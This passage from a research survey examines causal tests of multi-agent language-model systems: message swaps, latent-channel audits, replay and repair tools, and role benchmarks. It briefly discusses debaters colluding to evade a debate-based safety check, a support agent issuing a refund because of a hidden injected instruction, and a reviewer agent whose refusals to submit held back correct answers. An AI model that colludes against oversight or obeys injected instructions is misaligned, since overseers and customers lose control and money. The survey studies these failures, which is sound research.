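Jørgensen and colleagues extended this method to surrogates that contain agents. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. If country *c* pollutes by *q* and the world total is *Q*, each citizen's utility has the form

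*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

with different values of *a*, *b* and *d* for each citizen. An intervention lowers *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. In the low-level model, all 1,000 citizens are players and the result is an equilibrium among them. In the high-level model there are only five players, each a country with a utility of the same form and its own coefficients *A*, *B* and *D*. Setting the derivative of this utility to zero gives the country's best response:

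*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

Only the ratios *A*/*B* and *D*/*B* matter. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that interventions change only *A*/*B*, and trained a neural network to work out its new value for each country from the changes to the citizens. They used 1,000 interventions for training and another 500 for testing, with three voting rules:

- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG).** Citizens report their preferences, payments make it worthwhile to report them truthfully, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility.
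- **Median.** The country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- **Random dictator.** The country draws one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences.

The baseline always predicts the pollution that would occur without any intervention. For random dictator, this is an average over many draws.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model | Reduction in error |
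|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The VCG result checks the method but provides no new evidence about groups. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the same form, so the country is one agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from training. The median rule is the real test, because a median vote isn't guaranteed to follow a function of that form. The single-agent description may have succeeded partly because all citizens' preferences came from the same fairly narrow ranges. A country split into two hostile camps might behave less like a single agent.

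With random dictator, the one-agent model did worse than assuming that the intervention had no effect. In any single draw, each country does behave as one agent, the chosen citizen. But the next draw picks a different citizen with different preferences, so no single utility function fits the country across votes. A group can therefore pursue a goal on each occasion and still have no stable goal that an observer could use to predict its behavior.

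The failure does not show that every one-agent description of these countries would be poor. The test compared predictions with individual draws, and the model had no information about who would be dictator. The baseline error for this rule was nearly four times that for the other rules, which suggests that most of the variation came from the draw rather than the intervention. A model that predicted the average effect of an intervention, or that drew each country's goals at random, might have done much better. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude only that the intervention map is difficult to learn for this rule.

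### Proposals for language-model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest two uses for systems of language-model agents, as starting points for research. They ran no experiments on such systems.

One suggestion is that results like the proposition above might help to rule out collusion in debate, a safety method in which two models argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. The method depends on the debaters being real opponents, and if they colluded, they would in effect be one agent with some other goal. The assurance would be weak for frozen models, however, because two debaters that had learned to collude during training would meet the condition about fixed policies and still collude. The analysis would have to include the training process, where the adaptation took place.

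The other suggestion is to check whether agents that interact through messages, shared memory or a common environment have acquired a joint goal, and to identify it. To test the hypothesis that the team pursues the reward, a tester could change what earns the reward, let the agents adapt, and compare their behaviour with that of a single agent seeking the new reward. The framework can allow for agents that are only roughly rational. However, it describes the policies agents settle on, not how they reach them, and agents that learn together sometimes cycle through strategies without settling.

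## Replacing messages and steps in language-model agent systems

A tester can check a claim about agents' messages without retraining the agents, though testing a claim about the team's goal may require it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several experiments that replaced or altered messages and steps in running agent systems. Most measured how much a message or step affected the result rather than whether a designer's description was true.

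### Carrying out a swap

Before an interchange intervention on a running agent system, the tester writes down the alignment and the action predicted for each kind of pair of source and base runs. The tester records the source run, then the base run, saving every prompt, reply and tool result from the base run and a copy of its files and databases as they were when the critic finished. The tester then restores the base run to that point and inserts the source message wherever a later agent will read it. The later agents call their models again, and the tester compares the resulting action with the prediction.

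Restoring the base run keeps the plan fixed. The planner might write a different plan if rerun, and the swap would change two things at once. Shah notes that outputs from models hosted by a provider can vary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how the provider groups requests. A model on the tester's own machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, reproduced its outputs exactly.

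The later steps have to actually run, so the tester needs tools that are safe to use repeatedly. An executor that deletes files should work on a restored copy, and one that sends emails needs a simulated mail server. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave out real ones with side effects.

An intervention can fail because the run ends before the critic replies or because the connecting code drops the replacement message. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long computer-security tasks, therefore records whether each run reached the point of intervention and whether the message arrived. Its interventions start at a fixed turn or event, so the experimenters can't choose moments when the run is going well.

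### Controls for a swap

An executor might change its action after a swap for reasons unrelated to the verdict. Three controls help to separate these reasons. The tester can restore the run and rerun it with the original message, insert a message with the same verdict from another run, or insert one that also matches the length and format of the messages under test. Suppose a tester takes safe plans that the critic passed, runs 100 trials of each kind, and gets these results:

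| Message that the executor receives | Predicted action | Executor holds back |
|---|---|---|
| the original "pass" | act | 4 of 100 |
| a "pass" about another plan | act | 11 of 100 |
| a "pass" about another plan, as long as a veto and in the same format | act | 15 of 100 |
| a veto about another plan | hold | 83 of 100 |

In the plain rerun, the executor holds back 4 per cent of the time by chance. A message about the wrong plan adds 7 points, perhaps because it confuses the executor. Vetoes are usually longer than passes because they list objections, and the extra length adds another 4 points. The best estimate of the verdict's own effect is therefore 83 − 15 = 68 points. Subtracting only the 4 points from the plain rerun would give 79.

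*Beyond End-to-End Success* uses a control of the last kind. It pairs each "rescue" message, which removes a suspected obstacle, with a placebo of the same number of bytes and lines. It fixes both texts in advance and runs them with the same random seed for the environment. It then applies McNemar's exact test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes. For example, if the rescue message alone succeeded in nine pairs and the placebo alone in one, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance would be 2 × (1 + 10)/2¹⁰, or about 2 per cent.

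### An audit of messages made of network states

The most detailed use of such controls concerns *latent communication*, in which agents pass each other internal network states instead of text. As a language model reads, it stores lists of numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. In LatentMAS, a latent communication system, the sending agent's store of keys and values (its *KV cache*) becomes part of the receiving agent's. The developers attribute the system's gains to the thoughts the cache carries.

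*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, a July 2026 audit by Huixiang Zhang and Mahzabeen Emu, tested that explanation by changing the message just before it entered the receiver. Everything else about the receiver stayed the same. There were four settings:

- **No message.**
- **Current-example message.** The sender's normal message about the problem at hand.
- **Other-example message.** The sender's message about another problem from the same test set, of roughly the same length. Zhang and Emu averaged the results of four such messages.
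- **Self-generated message.** A message that the receiver made for itself through the same interface, with the same amount of computation.

They defined five measures:

| Measure | Question | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signaling | Does the message contain information about the sender, such as whether its answer is right? | Try to predict that information from the message |
| Positive listening | Does having a message change the receiver's predictions? | Compare the current message with no message |
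| Causal influence of communication | Does it matter to the predictions which message arrives? | Compare the current message with another example's |
| Content-attributable gain | Does content about this problem improve accuracy? | Current message's accuracy minus the other example's |
| Self-substitution gap | Does a separate sender improve accuracy? | Current message's accuracy minus the self-generated one's |

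The audit used two sizes of the Qwen3 language model, with four and eight billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The total effect of a message on accuracy splits into two parts:

current − none = (other example − none) + (current − other example).

In percentage points, the results were:

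| Task and model | Problems (total runs) | Total effect | Effect of another example's message | Gain from the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 (300) | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 (120) | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 (160) | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 (80) | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 (60) | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
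| MATH-500, 8B | 40 (40) | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, a message about a different problem reduced the smaller model's right answers by between 18 and 19, and putting the right content in the message restored 15 or 16 of them. These two effects nearly cancel, so the total effect is a loss of only three right answers in 300 runs. A builder who saw only the total might remove the channel as useless, when it might be better to find out why receiving a message does harm.

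Zhang and Emu report that the 95 per cent intervals for both of these parts exclude zero. They don't report this for the larger model, so its reversed signs may be due to chance. The ARC-Challenge intervals include zero. On MATH-500, the interval for the gain from the right content is 0.42 to 12.50 points for the smaller model and includes zero for the larger one. The samples are small, with only one run per problem. The total gains of 15 and 10 points amount to nine problems out of 60 and four out of 40.

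The self-generated messages show that useful content doesn't always require a second agent. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, although the interval for this difference includes zero. On MATH-500, the larger model scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (interval 2.50 to 20.00). Its own message was no better than no message, yet the sender's messages about *other* problems raised accuracy by 8.13 points. The reason is unclear, and with only 40 problems, the pattern may not hold in a larger sample.

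Changes in the receiver's predictions were also a poor guide to accuracy. Zhang and Emu measured how much a message shifted the receiver's probabilities for the first word of the answer. Large shifts did not always improve accuracy on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, while accuracy on MATH-500 improved even in runs with small shifts.

The two parts of the split always sum to the total, because the formula subtracts the accuracy with the other example's message and then adds it back, so the split does not prove that there are two separate mechanisms. A message about another problem may mislead the receiver, for example by supplying the wrong numbers. That harm would appear in the table both as a loss from receiving a message and as a gain from the right content.

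### A larger audit with a better baseline

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, used a baseline that avoids this problem. They gave the sender a list of four invented names, each with an invented code word. The receiver saw only one code word and had to say which name it belonged to, choosing from four options. For the baseline, the sender processed a list in the same format that could not answer the question. In three rounds of 500 questions, Qwen3-8B gave these results:

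| Cache that the receiver got | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| the right one | 500, 500, 500 |
| one from an irrelevant list | 126, 122, 117 |
| another example's | 53, 60, 53 |
| all zeros | 8, 11, 8 |

The receiver did worse with another example's cache than with an irrelevant list because it followed the wrong information. About 64 per cent of its answers matched the other example's label, compared with 21 to 23 per cent under the irrelevant list. The average gain from the right cache is 88.9 points when measured against another example's cache and 75.7 when measured against the irrelevant list, so the choice of baseline changes the result by 13 points.

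Cheng and colleagues also tested ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone. They used 500 questions per setting in each of five rounds. They concluded that, for three sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, scores with the right cache and with a mismatched one differed by less than 2.8 points. They chose this limit because it is the average gain that LatentMAS's developers report over communication in text.

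This conflicts with the 5.17 points that Zhang and Emu found for the smaller model on GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues' estimate is more reliable because their sample is larger, but they took their questions from the benchmark's training set. If the models had already seen those questions, they would have needed the message less.

On MedQA, a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4 (90 per cent interval −1.34 to 2.14). Almost any properly formed cache would do, so a tester who only blanked the message would have wrongly concluded that the receiver relied on its contents. The same may be true of text, since an executor that stalls when the critic's message is missing might carry on with any message in its place.

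### Causal Agent Replay

Most tools for text-based agents start from a failed run and look for the step that caused the failure. Shah's Causal Agent Replay represents a run as a causal model and can change it in five ways. It can resample an agent's action from the same language model, force a chosen action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation history, or switch to another language model from a given step onwards.

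To find the step responsible for a bad outcome, the tool uses only the redraw. It keeps everything before a step unchanged, has the model choose that step again, and reruns the rest many times. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the step had an effect. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the decision often prevents the refund, but redrawing the confirmation never does, because the refund has already been issued.

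Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, so even the harmless order lookup appears to have an effect. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero and calls it the *point of commitment*. After that step, redrawing no longer prevents the failure.

Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose these are steps 1 and 2, and each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when redrawn. Redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, so the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing step 2 alone lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although the chance of failure can fall by only 0.91.

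The tool's other score, the *Shapley value*, divides the total fairly. It measures how much the chance of failure rises when a step keeps its original mistake, averaged over the orders in which the steps could be fixed in place:

- If step 1 comes before step 2, the chance rises from 0.09 to 0.30, which is 0.21.
- If step 1 comes after step 2, the chance rises from 0.30 to 1, which is 0.70.
- The average is 0.455, and step 2 gets the same by symmetry.

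Shah tested both scores on small artificial models with known answers. In a three-step model with one decisive step, the redraw method identified that step. In another model, where failure required two mistakes, the estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Their total was 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. These results show that the calculations work, but the models are far simpler than a real agent run.

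The redraw method also misses an agent's influence when its message doesn't vary. Suppose the critic always passes plans that lack a backup, because its instructions don't mention backups. Redrawing its message produces another "pass" every time, so the critic appears to have no effect, even if a veto would have stopped the executor. A tester has to force a veto to detect this influence, which the tool can do. The tool could also carry out an interchange intervention by using a message from a source run as the forced action.

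### CausalFlow

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) look for corrections to single steps that would make a failed run succeed. Their program treats the run as a chain in which every step can depend on all earlier ones. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections. The program inserts each correction, works through the later steps again and checks whether the task now succeeds. A step's responsibility score is 1 if at least one correction works and 0 otherwise. If several work, the program keeps the smallest edit.

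| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | How the program checked repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | unclear |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | ran the code |
| SealQA Hard (web research) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | a model predicted the outcome |
| MedBrowseComp (medical research) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | a model predicted the outcome |
| **All** | **1,299** | **555 (42.7%)** | |

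Only the 201 MBPP repairs are certain to come from real reruns. For GSM8K, the main text says a model predicted the outcomes, but the appendix says the program executed the reruns. The MBPP counts also contain an error, since 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011 runs, but the table gives a total of 947.

Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each web-based benchmark and found precision of 90.9 per cent on SealQA Hard and 86.2 per cent on MedBrowseComp. They did not test the responsibility scores on runs with a known cause. They measured the scores' precision by checking whether a flagged step has a successful correction, which is also the condition for flagging it.

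A score that needs only one success in three attempts can be high by chance. If a rerun has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). A comparison with three uncorrected reruns would show how much of the score is due to chance, but the reported comparisons are with other repair methods. The model that proposed corrections was also given the right answer, with instructions not to use it directly. Without the answer, performance fell by 21 points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp, so some of the repairs may have added missing knowledge instead of undoing a mistake.

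CausalFlow is still useful to a developer who wants small fixes. On MBPP, one alternative, which asked the model to improve its work, repaired 80.3 per cent of failures but made larger edits. On the two web-based benchmarks, CausalFlow repaired more failures than either alternative.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write corrected steps and simulate what would have happened, with no reruns. On Who&When, the benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, this improved accuracy in naming the responsible step by up to 8.27 per cent over earlier methods. That accuracy measures agreement with human labels, which is weaker evidence about causes than a real rerun.

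### How altered answers spread

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how a team's arrangement affects the spread of mistakes. They built teams of six agents with different roles, all running on GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. The arrangements ranged from a chain, where each agent receives messages from one other, to a full network, where each agent receives messages from all those before it. The agents answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

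Shen and colleagues selected 500 questions that a team answered correctly and 500 that it answered wrongly. On the first set, they changed one agent's instructions to make it give a wrong answer. On the second, they put the right answer into one agent's prompt. In both cases they recorded whether the team's final answer changed between right and wrong. For a team of *N* agents, the score is

(1/*N*) × the sum over agents of flip/√*d*,

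where flip is 1 if changing that agent's answer changed the result and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the agent's number of links.

Wrong answers spread most in the full network, and the score was up to 19 per cent lower in the chain. Right answers also spread most in the full network, where the score was 10.5 per cent higher than in the chain. Teams with a moderate number of links had the highest overall accuracy.

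Dividing by √*d* probably understates the contrast between the full network and the chain. If *d* counts both incoming and outgoing links, every agent in the full network has five, so each flip counts as 0.45. In the chain, a flip counts as 1 for the two end agents and 0.71 for the others. The full network scored higher despite its smaller weights, so its actual share of flips must have exceeded the chain's by more than the scores suggest.

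*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents E2-Explainer, a method that blocks the message on one link, reruns the team, and measures how much the task score falls and whether the final answers become less consistent. The method counts any gain as zero, so random gains cannot cancel random losses, and a useless link can receive a positive score. E2-Explainer is mainly meant to find links that a team can do without, and the researchers report lower costs with competitive performance after removing them.

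### How these tests differ from causal abstraction

All of these methods except DCFA can change a system and rerun it, which makes them much better evidence about causes than logs. But their scores answer different questions from a test of a designer's description:

| Method | What it changes | What the score records |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Emu, Cheng and colleagues | the message between two agents | the change in accuracy |
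| Causal Agent Replay | one step, by drawing it again | the change in how often the run fails |
| CausalFlow | one step, by correcting it | whether any correction leads to success |
| Shen and colleagues | one agent's answer, through its prompt | whether the team's result flips between right and wrong |
| Causal abstraction test | a message, using one from a source run | whether the outcome is the one the description predicts |

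For example, the critic's verdict matters both in system A, where the executor obeys the critic, and in system C, where the plan must also pass the executor's own screening. A test of whether the message matters therefore gives the same result for both systems, although the designer's description is true only of system A.

A repair is even less informative here because it doesn't show what the critic contributes. If an unsafe plan gets through and causes damage, replacing it with a safe plan prevents the damage in all three systems, including system B, whose executor ignores the critic. The planner's step therefore gets a responsibility score of 1 in each system, which may still be exactly what a developer needs to know.

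Task scores can even drop when a system behaves as its description predicts. When a tester gives system A a false "pass" on an unsafe plan, the system carries out the plan, as the description predicted. This counts as a failure in an accuracy score but as a match in a causal abstraction test.

With little extra work, Shen and colleagues' experiment could test a description of how a team of agents decides. A designer might claim that the team decides by majority vote. If so, changing one agent's answer should alter the result only when the vote is close. A tester would compare each result with that prediction instead of counting how often the result changes.

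### Swaps with a predicted answer

Two studies, both using messages made of learned vectors, have compared the results of swaps with a specific predicted answer. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used models that write by repeatedly revising a partly blank answer. Each agent had part of a problem and sent four lists of 128 numbers to the other. In a task with chains of facts, the receiver was right 72.9 per cent of the time with the proper message and 8.6 per cent without one. When the researchers changed a fact on the sender's side, the receiver gave the newly correct answer 72.9 per cent of the time.

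The two figures match, which suggests that the receiver followed the new fact about as well as it followed the original. On another task, in which one agent asks for a code and the other looks it up, a larger model gave the predicted answer every time. However, the researchers trained the channel for each task, and for the smaller model this training included pairs of right and wrong messages. As with interchange intervention training in single networks, success then shows that the training worked but gives little evidence about agents without such training.

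The same study shows why a tester must choose the right round for a swap. In the code task, a single exchange just before the final answer gave 10.8 per cent accuracy, because the second agent learned too late which code to look up. On science questions where each agent could work on its own fact first, one late exchange gave 87.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.8 per cent for four rounds.

Marincat's relay of four modules comes closest to a full test. In its description, each message carries the running value of a calculation, and later modules apply their operations to that value. The arithmetic wraps around at 17. If the running value is 5 and the remaining operation is "double it and add 3", the answer is 13. A tester who inserts a message with the value 9 should get 21 − 17 = 4.

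In the six systems Marincat examined, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 74 to 100 per cent of cases. Systems that were better at the task gave the predicted answer more often. Replacing the messages with noise left at most 11 per cent of answers correct. Together with the earlier swaps between messages of equal value, these results are good evidence that the messages carry the running value. Only the strongest system passed all the thresholds Marincat had set in advance for these swaps, and he uses the phrase "exact causal abstraction" only for that system.

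The result also depends on training conditions. When Marincat let the modules see the whole problem instead of only their own parts, all nine systems he could retest fell to roughly chance level. The description is therefore accurate for the system as trained, but would not hold after a change that a builder might consider harmless.

Theory is more advanced than experiment for agents that communicate in text. In *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym developed a logic for changes to the rules of individual components and applied it, in a theoretical example, to a system that retrieves documents before answering. If two parts of a system affect each other only through a declared interface, changing one part without changing the interface cannot invalidate what a designer has established about the other. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real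 agent system has such an interface.

A few searches of preprints, up to October 2026, found no study that runs the full test on a text-based agent pipeline, which means swapping in messages from source runs and using a stated description to predict the result of each swap. Such a study may exist elsewhere. Causal Agent Replay can already force a chosen message and rerun what follows, so software is not the main obstacle. A tester would still have to supply the description, the alignment, and a reliable way to read verdicts and actions from text.

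## Experiments on whether agents perform their assigned roles

A designer's description also includes what each agent is supposed to do with the material it receives. A tester can check this without running the whole team by writing the material in advance, changing one property of it and comparing the agent's responses. Xie and colleagues used this method in their benchmark, RI-Bench, which tests the agent at the top of a hierarchy. That agent turns its subordinates' reports into a decision. An agent that weighs arguments and one that counts votes usually reach the same decision, so Xie and colleagues wrote reports that should lead the two to different decisions.

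### Three institutions with written duties

The benchmark uses public records from three institutions whose rules give the senior role a definite duty:

| Setting | Senior agent's duty | Controlled change | Failure that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | weigh the reviewers' arguments instead of counting votes | three vague reviews outvote one specific review, or three specific reviews outvote a vague one | the decision follows the vague majority |
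| US Supreme Court | check the lawyers' claims against the record | one side's argument misstates a fact about the case's history | the ruling repeats the error as fact |
| UK parliamentary inquiry | report evidence with the limits that witnesses put on it | two witnesses' main claims each gain two limitations, such as a small sample | the report cites a claim without either limitation |

For peer review, Xie and colleagues used 118 real papers, of which the conference had accepted 58 and rejected 60. A language model wrote eight new reviews of each paper, four for a control version and four for an adversarial one. Specific reviews cited the paper's contents, while generic ones followed a template. In the control version, three specific reviews supported the conference's real decision and one generic review opposed it. In the adversarial version, three generic reviews opposed the real decision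 and one specific review supported it. Both versions included the same paper and authors' reply.

Eight models played the senior roles in 12,392 runs, which also covered 120 court cases, 120 inquiries and a second set of papers. A basic prompt gave only the role's title and the task. An obligation prompt also listed the role's duties, such as the chair's duty to judge arguments by their evidence instead of counting votes.

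| Failure | Basic prompt | Obligation prompt | Range across models, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| followed the vague majority | 48% | 28% | 20% to 71% |
| repeated the planted error | 3% | 3% | 0% to 7% |
| dropped both limitations from a cited claim | 47% | 33% | 20% to 65% |

Across both prompts, 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9 per cent) adopted the planted error. The agents therefore did much better when they could check a fact against a document than when they had to judge the quality of an argument or preserve a qualification.

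The peer-review experiment needed an adversarial version because the control version could not distinguish between two descriptions, "the chair follows the majority" and "the chair follows the specific reviews". With the basic prompt, the decision agreed with the majority in 99 per cent of control runs, but both descriptions predict this because the majority wrote the specific reviews. The adversarial version set a specific review against a vague majority. The first description was then right 48 per cent of the time and the second 52 per cent, so neither fits the models as a group. Individual models showed clearer tendencies, with Claude Opus 5 siding with the specific review on 80 per cent of papers and GLM-5.3 siding with the vague majority on 71 per cent.

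### Comparing with the paper alone

A chair that reads the paper and agrees with the majority has not failed. To allow for this, Xie and colleagues gave the same models the paper without the reviews or reply. With the basic prompt, the models disagreed with the conference's real decision 31 per cent of the time. A chair that ignored the reviews would therefore side with the adversarial majority in about 31 per cent of cases, and the reviews account for the other 17 points of the observed rate. This excess was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. It disappeared with the obligation prompt, where chairs followed the majority in 28 per cent of cases, below the 34 per cent expected from the paper alone.

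Deleting every numerical score changed the rate at which chairs followed the majority by at most 3 percentage points, so the text of the reviews was enough to produce the effect. The size of the majority mattered more. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs with the basic prompt followed a vague majority of two to one in 28 per cent of cases, three to one in 53 per cent and four to one in 62 per cent.

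The obligation prompt seems to have made chairs more wary of majorities without making them better at weighing arguments. It also lowered agreement with the majority in the control version, from 99 to 91 per cent, even though the majority there had written the specific reviews. When two specific reviews faced two generic ones, support for the specific side fell with the prompt, from 86 to 83 per cent if that side agreed with the real decision and from 51 to 48 per cent if it did not.

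It is also uncertain whether chairs should have sided with the specific reviewer. In a pilot, two machine-learning annotators compared the two sides on four papers. Both found that the dissenter's individual points were accurate more often than the majority's, but one judged the majority better grounded on all four papers and the other on three. Four papers are too few to settle this, but the experiment is much stronger evidence that chairs respond to the number of reviewers on each side than that they neglect their duty by doing so.

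### Reliance on a model judge

A simple program can read the peer-review decisions, because each ends in "accept" or "reject". The court and parliamentary results depend on another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which labelled each ruling or report and had to support the label with an exact quotation. Phrase-matching rules alone would have counted 396 adopted errors instead of 111, mainly because many rulings quoted the error while rejecting it.

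Three people labelled a sample of 100 rulings and 100 reports. By majority, they confirmed only 5 of the 15 adopted errors that the model judge had found in the sample and found no others, so the rate of 2.9 per cent may be too high. When Xie and colleagues adjusted the overall results to match each annotator's reading, the rate of adopted errors ranged from 0 to 13 per cent. The rate of dropped limitations ranged from 14 to 83 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the model judge over both prompts. One annotator had departed from the guidelines, and adjusting to that person's labels removed the benefit of the obligation prompt in both settings. The parliamentary figures are therefore useful for comparing models under one reading, but they are a poor guide to how often limitations are dropped.

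The low rate in the court setting may also occur because the cases are real, and a model can use a case's history memorized in training instead of checking the record. A test with invented cases would distinguish between the two explanations, because no model could have memorized their histories.

### Does the second tier review the first?

The peer-review setting had two tiers. An area chair read the paper, the reviews and the reply, and wrote a recommendation. A program chair received the recommendation and all the same material, and made the final decision. A designer would naturally say that the program chair reviews the area chair's recommendation.

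With the basic prompt, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 adversarial runs (98.8 per cent). Even when the obligation prompt told it to override any recommendation that merely counted votes, the program chair agreed in 891 of 939 runs (94.9 per cent). One model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced 28 of those 48 disagreements. Nearly half of the decisions under the basic prompt followed a vague majority, so a program chair that reviewed the area chair's work would have had many occasions to object. The near-total agreement is good reason to doubt that the program chair did review that work.

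Xie and colleagues conclude that the tendency to follow the majority starts with the area chair and passes through the program chair. The agreement between the two chairs does not establish this, because it comes from ordinary runs. The same model played both chairs and read the same paper and reviews, so the program chair might have reached the same decision without the area chair's recommendation.

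In another part of the benchmark, Xie and colleagues kept the reviewers' real three-to-one votes on 119 other papers and changed only which side argued well. With the basic prompt, the final decision stayed the same in 691 of 711 pairs, or 97 per cent. These papers were easier than the adversarial ones, because the real majority usually matched the conference's decision. For the adversarial papers, a tester would need to run the program chair without a recommendation and measure how often it still agrees with the area chair.

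The direct test is to swap the area chair's recommendation and keep the paper, reviews and reply the same. Suitable replacements probably exist already, since all eight models read identical reviews. GLM-5.3 followed the vague majority on 84 papers and Claude Opus 5 on about 24, so their final decisions differed on at least 60 of the 118. Their recommendations must have differed on nearly as many. A tester could therefore give one model's program chair the other model's recommendation about the same reviews. As with the message swaps described earlier, a recommendation from the other model that gives the same verdict as the original would control for differences in style.

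The quality of the inserted recommendation matters too. Suppose that it always opposes the decision the program chair would make without one:

| How the program chair works | Inserted recommendation is well argued | Inserted recommendation only counts votes |
|---|---|---|
| copies the recommendation | decision changes | decision changes |
| decides from the paper and reviews alone | decision stays | decision stays |
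| reviews the recommendation | decision changes | decision stays |

Only the third row fits the designer's description. If every inserted recommendation were well argued, a chair that reviews recommendations would look the same as one that copies them. A reviewing chair would also look the same as one that decides alone if every inserted recommendation only counted votes.

### A reviewer that controls submission

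Even a reviewer that examines its colleagues' work needs some authority over the result. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) argues that adding a reviewer does not settle when its recommendation can overrule the first agent, and that a reviewer with such authority may spoil correct proposals as well as fix wrong ones. In its experiments, an explicit menu of actions stopped one of two models from spoiling correct proposals, but that model also declined to make useful corrections.

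Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, studied a team in which the connecting code gives the reviewer this authority. A planner breaks down a problem, an executor solves it and a reviewer decides whether to submit the answer. If the reviewer submits it, an outside evaluator that knows the correct answer either passes the submission or returns a failure with a hint. Otherwise, the team starts another cycle and gets no feedback. Each team has at most six cycles, and all three agents use the same model.

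For comparison, a role-free team had the same number of agents, order of turns and budget, but all three agents received the same short prompt, which asked them to continue the work and give a current best answer. The third agent still decided whether to submit, and all three received the evaluator's feedback. Yang and colleagues ran both teams with three models on competition mathematics and with two of those models on college science problems.

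Role prompts produced a division of labour. On the mathematics problems, all three agents stated a final answer in the first cycle in at most 12 per cent of runs with roles, compared with at least 88 per cent of runs without them. Yet the roles did not improve the team's first submitted answer. For the model gemma-4, that answer was right 80.2 per cent of the time both with and without roles. An accurate description of who does what can therefore still be wrong about why the team succeeds.

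After a wrong first answer, the gemma-4 team with roles went on to find the right answer in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for the role-free team. The role-free team recovered more often in all five combinations of model and subject. The gemma-4 team with roles may have recovered less often because it submitted fewer answers in these runs, an average of 1.27 compared with 3.20 for the role-free team. The reviewer's instructions forbade approval immediately after a failure, but this rule covered only 19 per cent of its refusals.

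To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts word for word and had the code submit an answer in every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. They did this once, with gemma-4 on 400 mathematics problems:

| Team | First answer right | Recovered after a wrong first answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| roles, reviewer controls submission | 77.3% | 18 of 91 (20%) | 81.8% |
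| roles, code submits every answer | 76.8% | 57 of 93 (61%) | 91.0% |
| no roles | 79.5% | 45 of 82 (55%) | 90.8% |

This is close to the intervention needed to test a veto. It overrides the reviewer's decision without changing the agents' instructions, and the outcome changes sharply. The reviewer's refusals did hold back answers, and in this setting they did harm.

However, the setting favours frequent submission. The evaluator is always informed, attempts within the budget carry no penalty, and the run stops as soon as an answer is right. If submitting meant running commands on a company's servers, a cautious reviewer might be worth having. Yang and colleagues describe this run as exploratory.

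Their analysis of equal feedback is less conclusive. When they cut each role-free run short so that both teams had received the same number of verdicts, recovery differed by only 0.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.4 to 3.3). But many of these comparisons were bound to tie, because a run that stops after one failed verdict cannot recover. Correcting a scoring defect gave the team with roles a lead of 2.9 points. The forced submissions are better evidence that access to feedback matters.

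Yang and colleagues also tried to enforce the roles through message formats, giving the planner no field for an answer. The planner never stated one, but it could still work one out, because a message format doesn't control which part of the problem an agent solves. A model that judged a sample of these runs found no real division of labour in 7 to 19 per cent of first cycles. Between 8 and 17 per cent of runs never finished, because agents kept producing messages in the wrong format, and final accuracy did not improve for any model.

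### When a verifier helps

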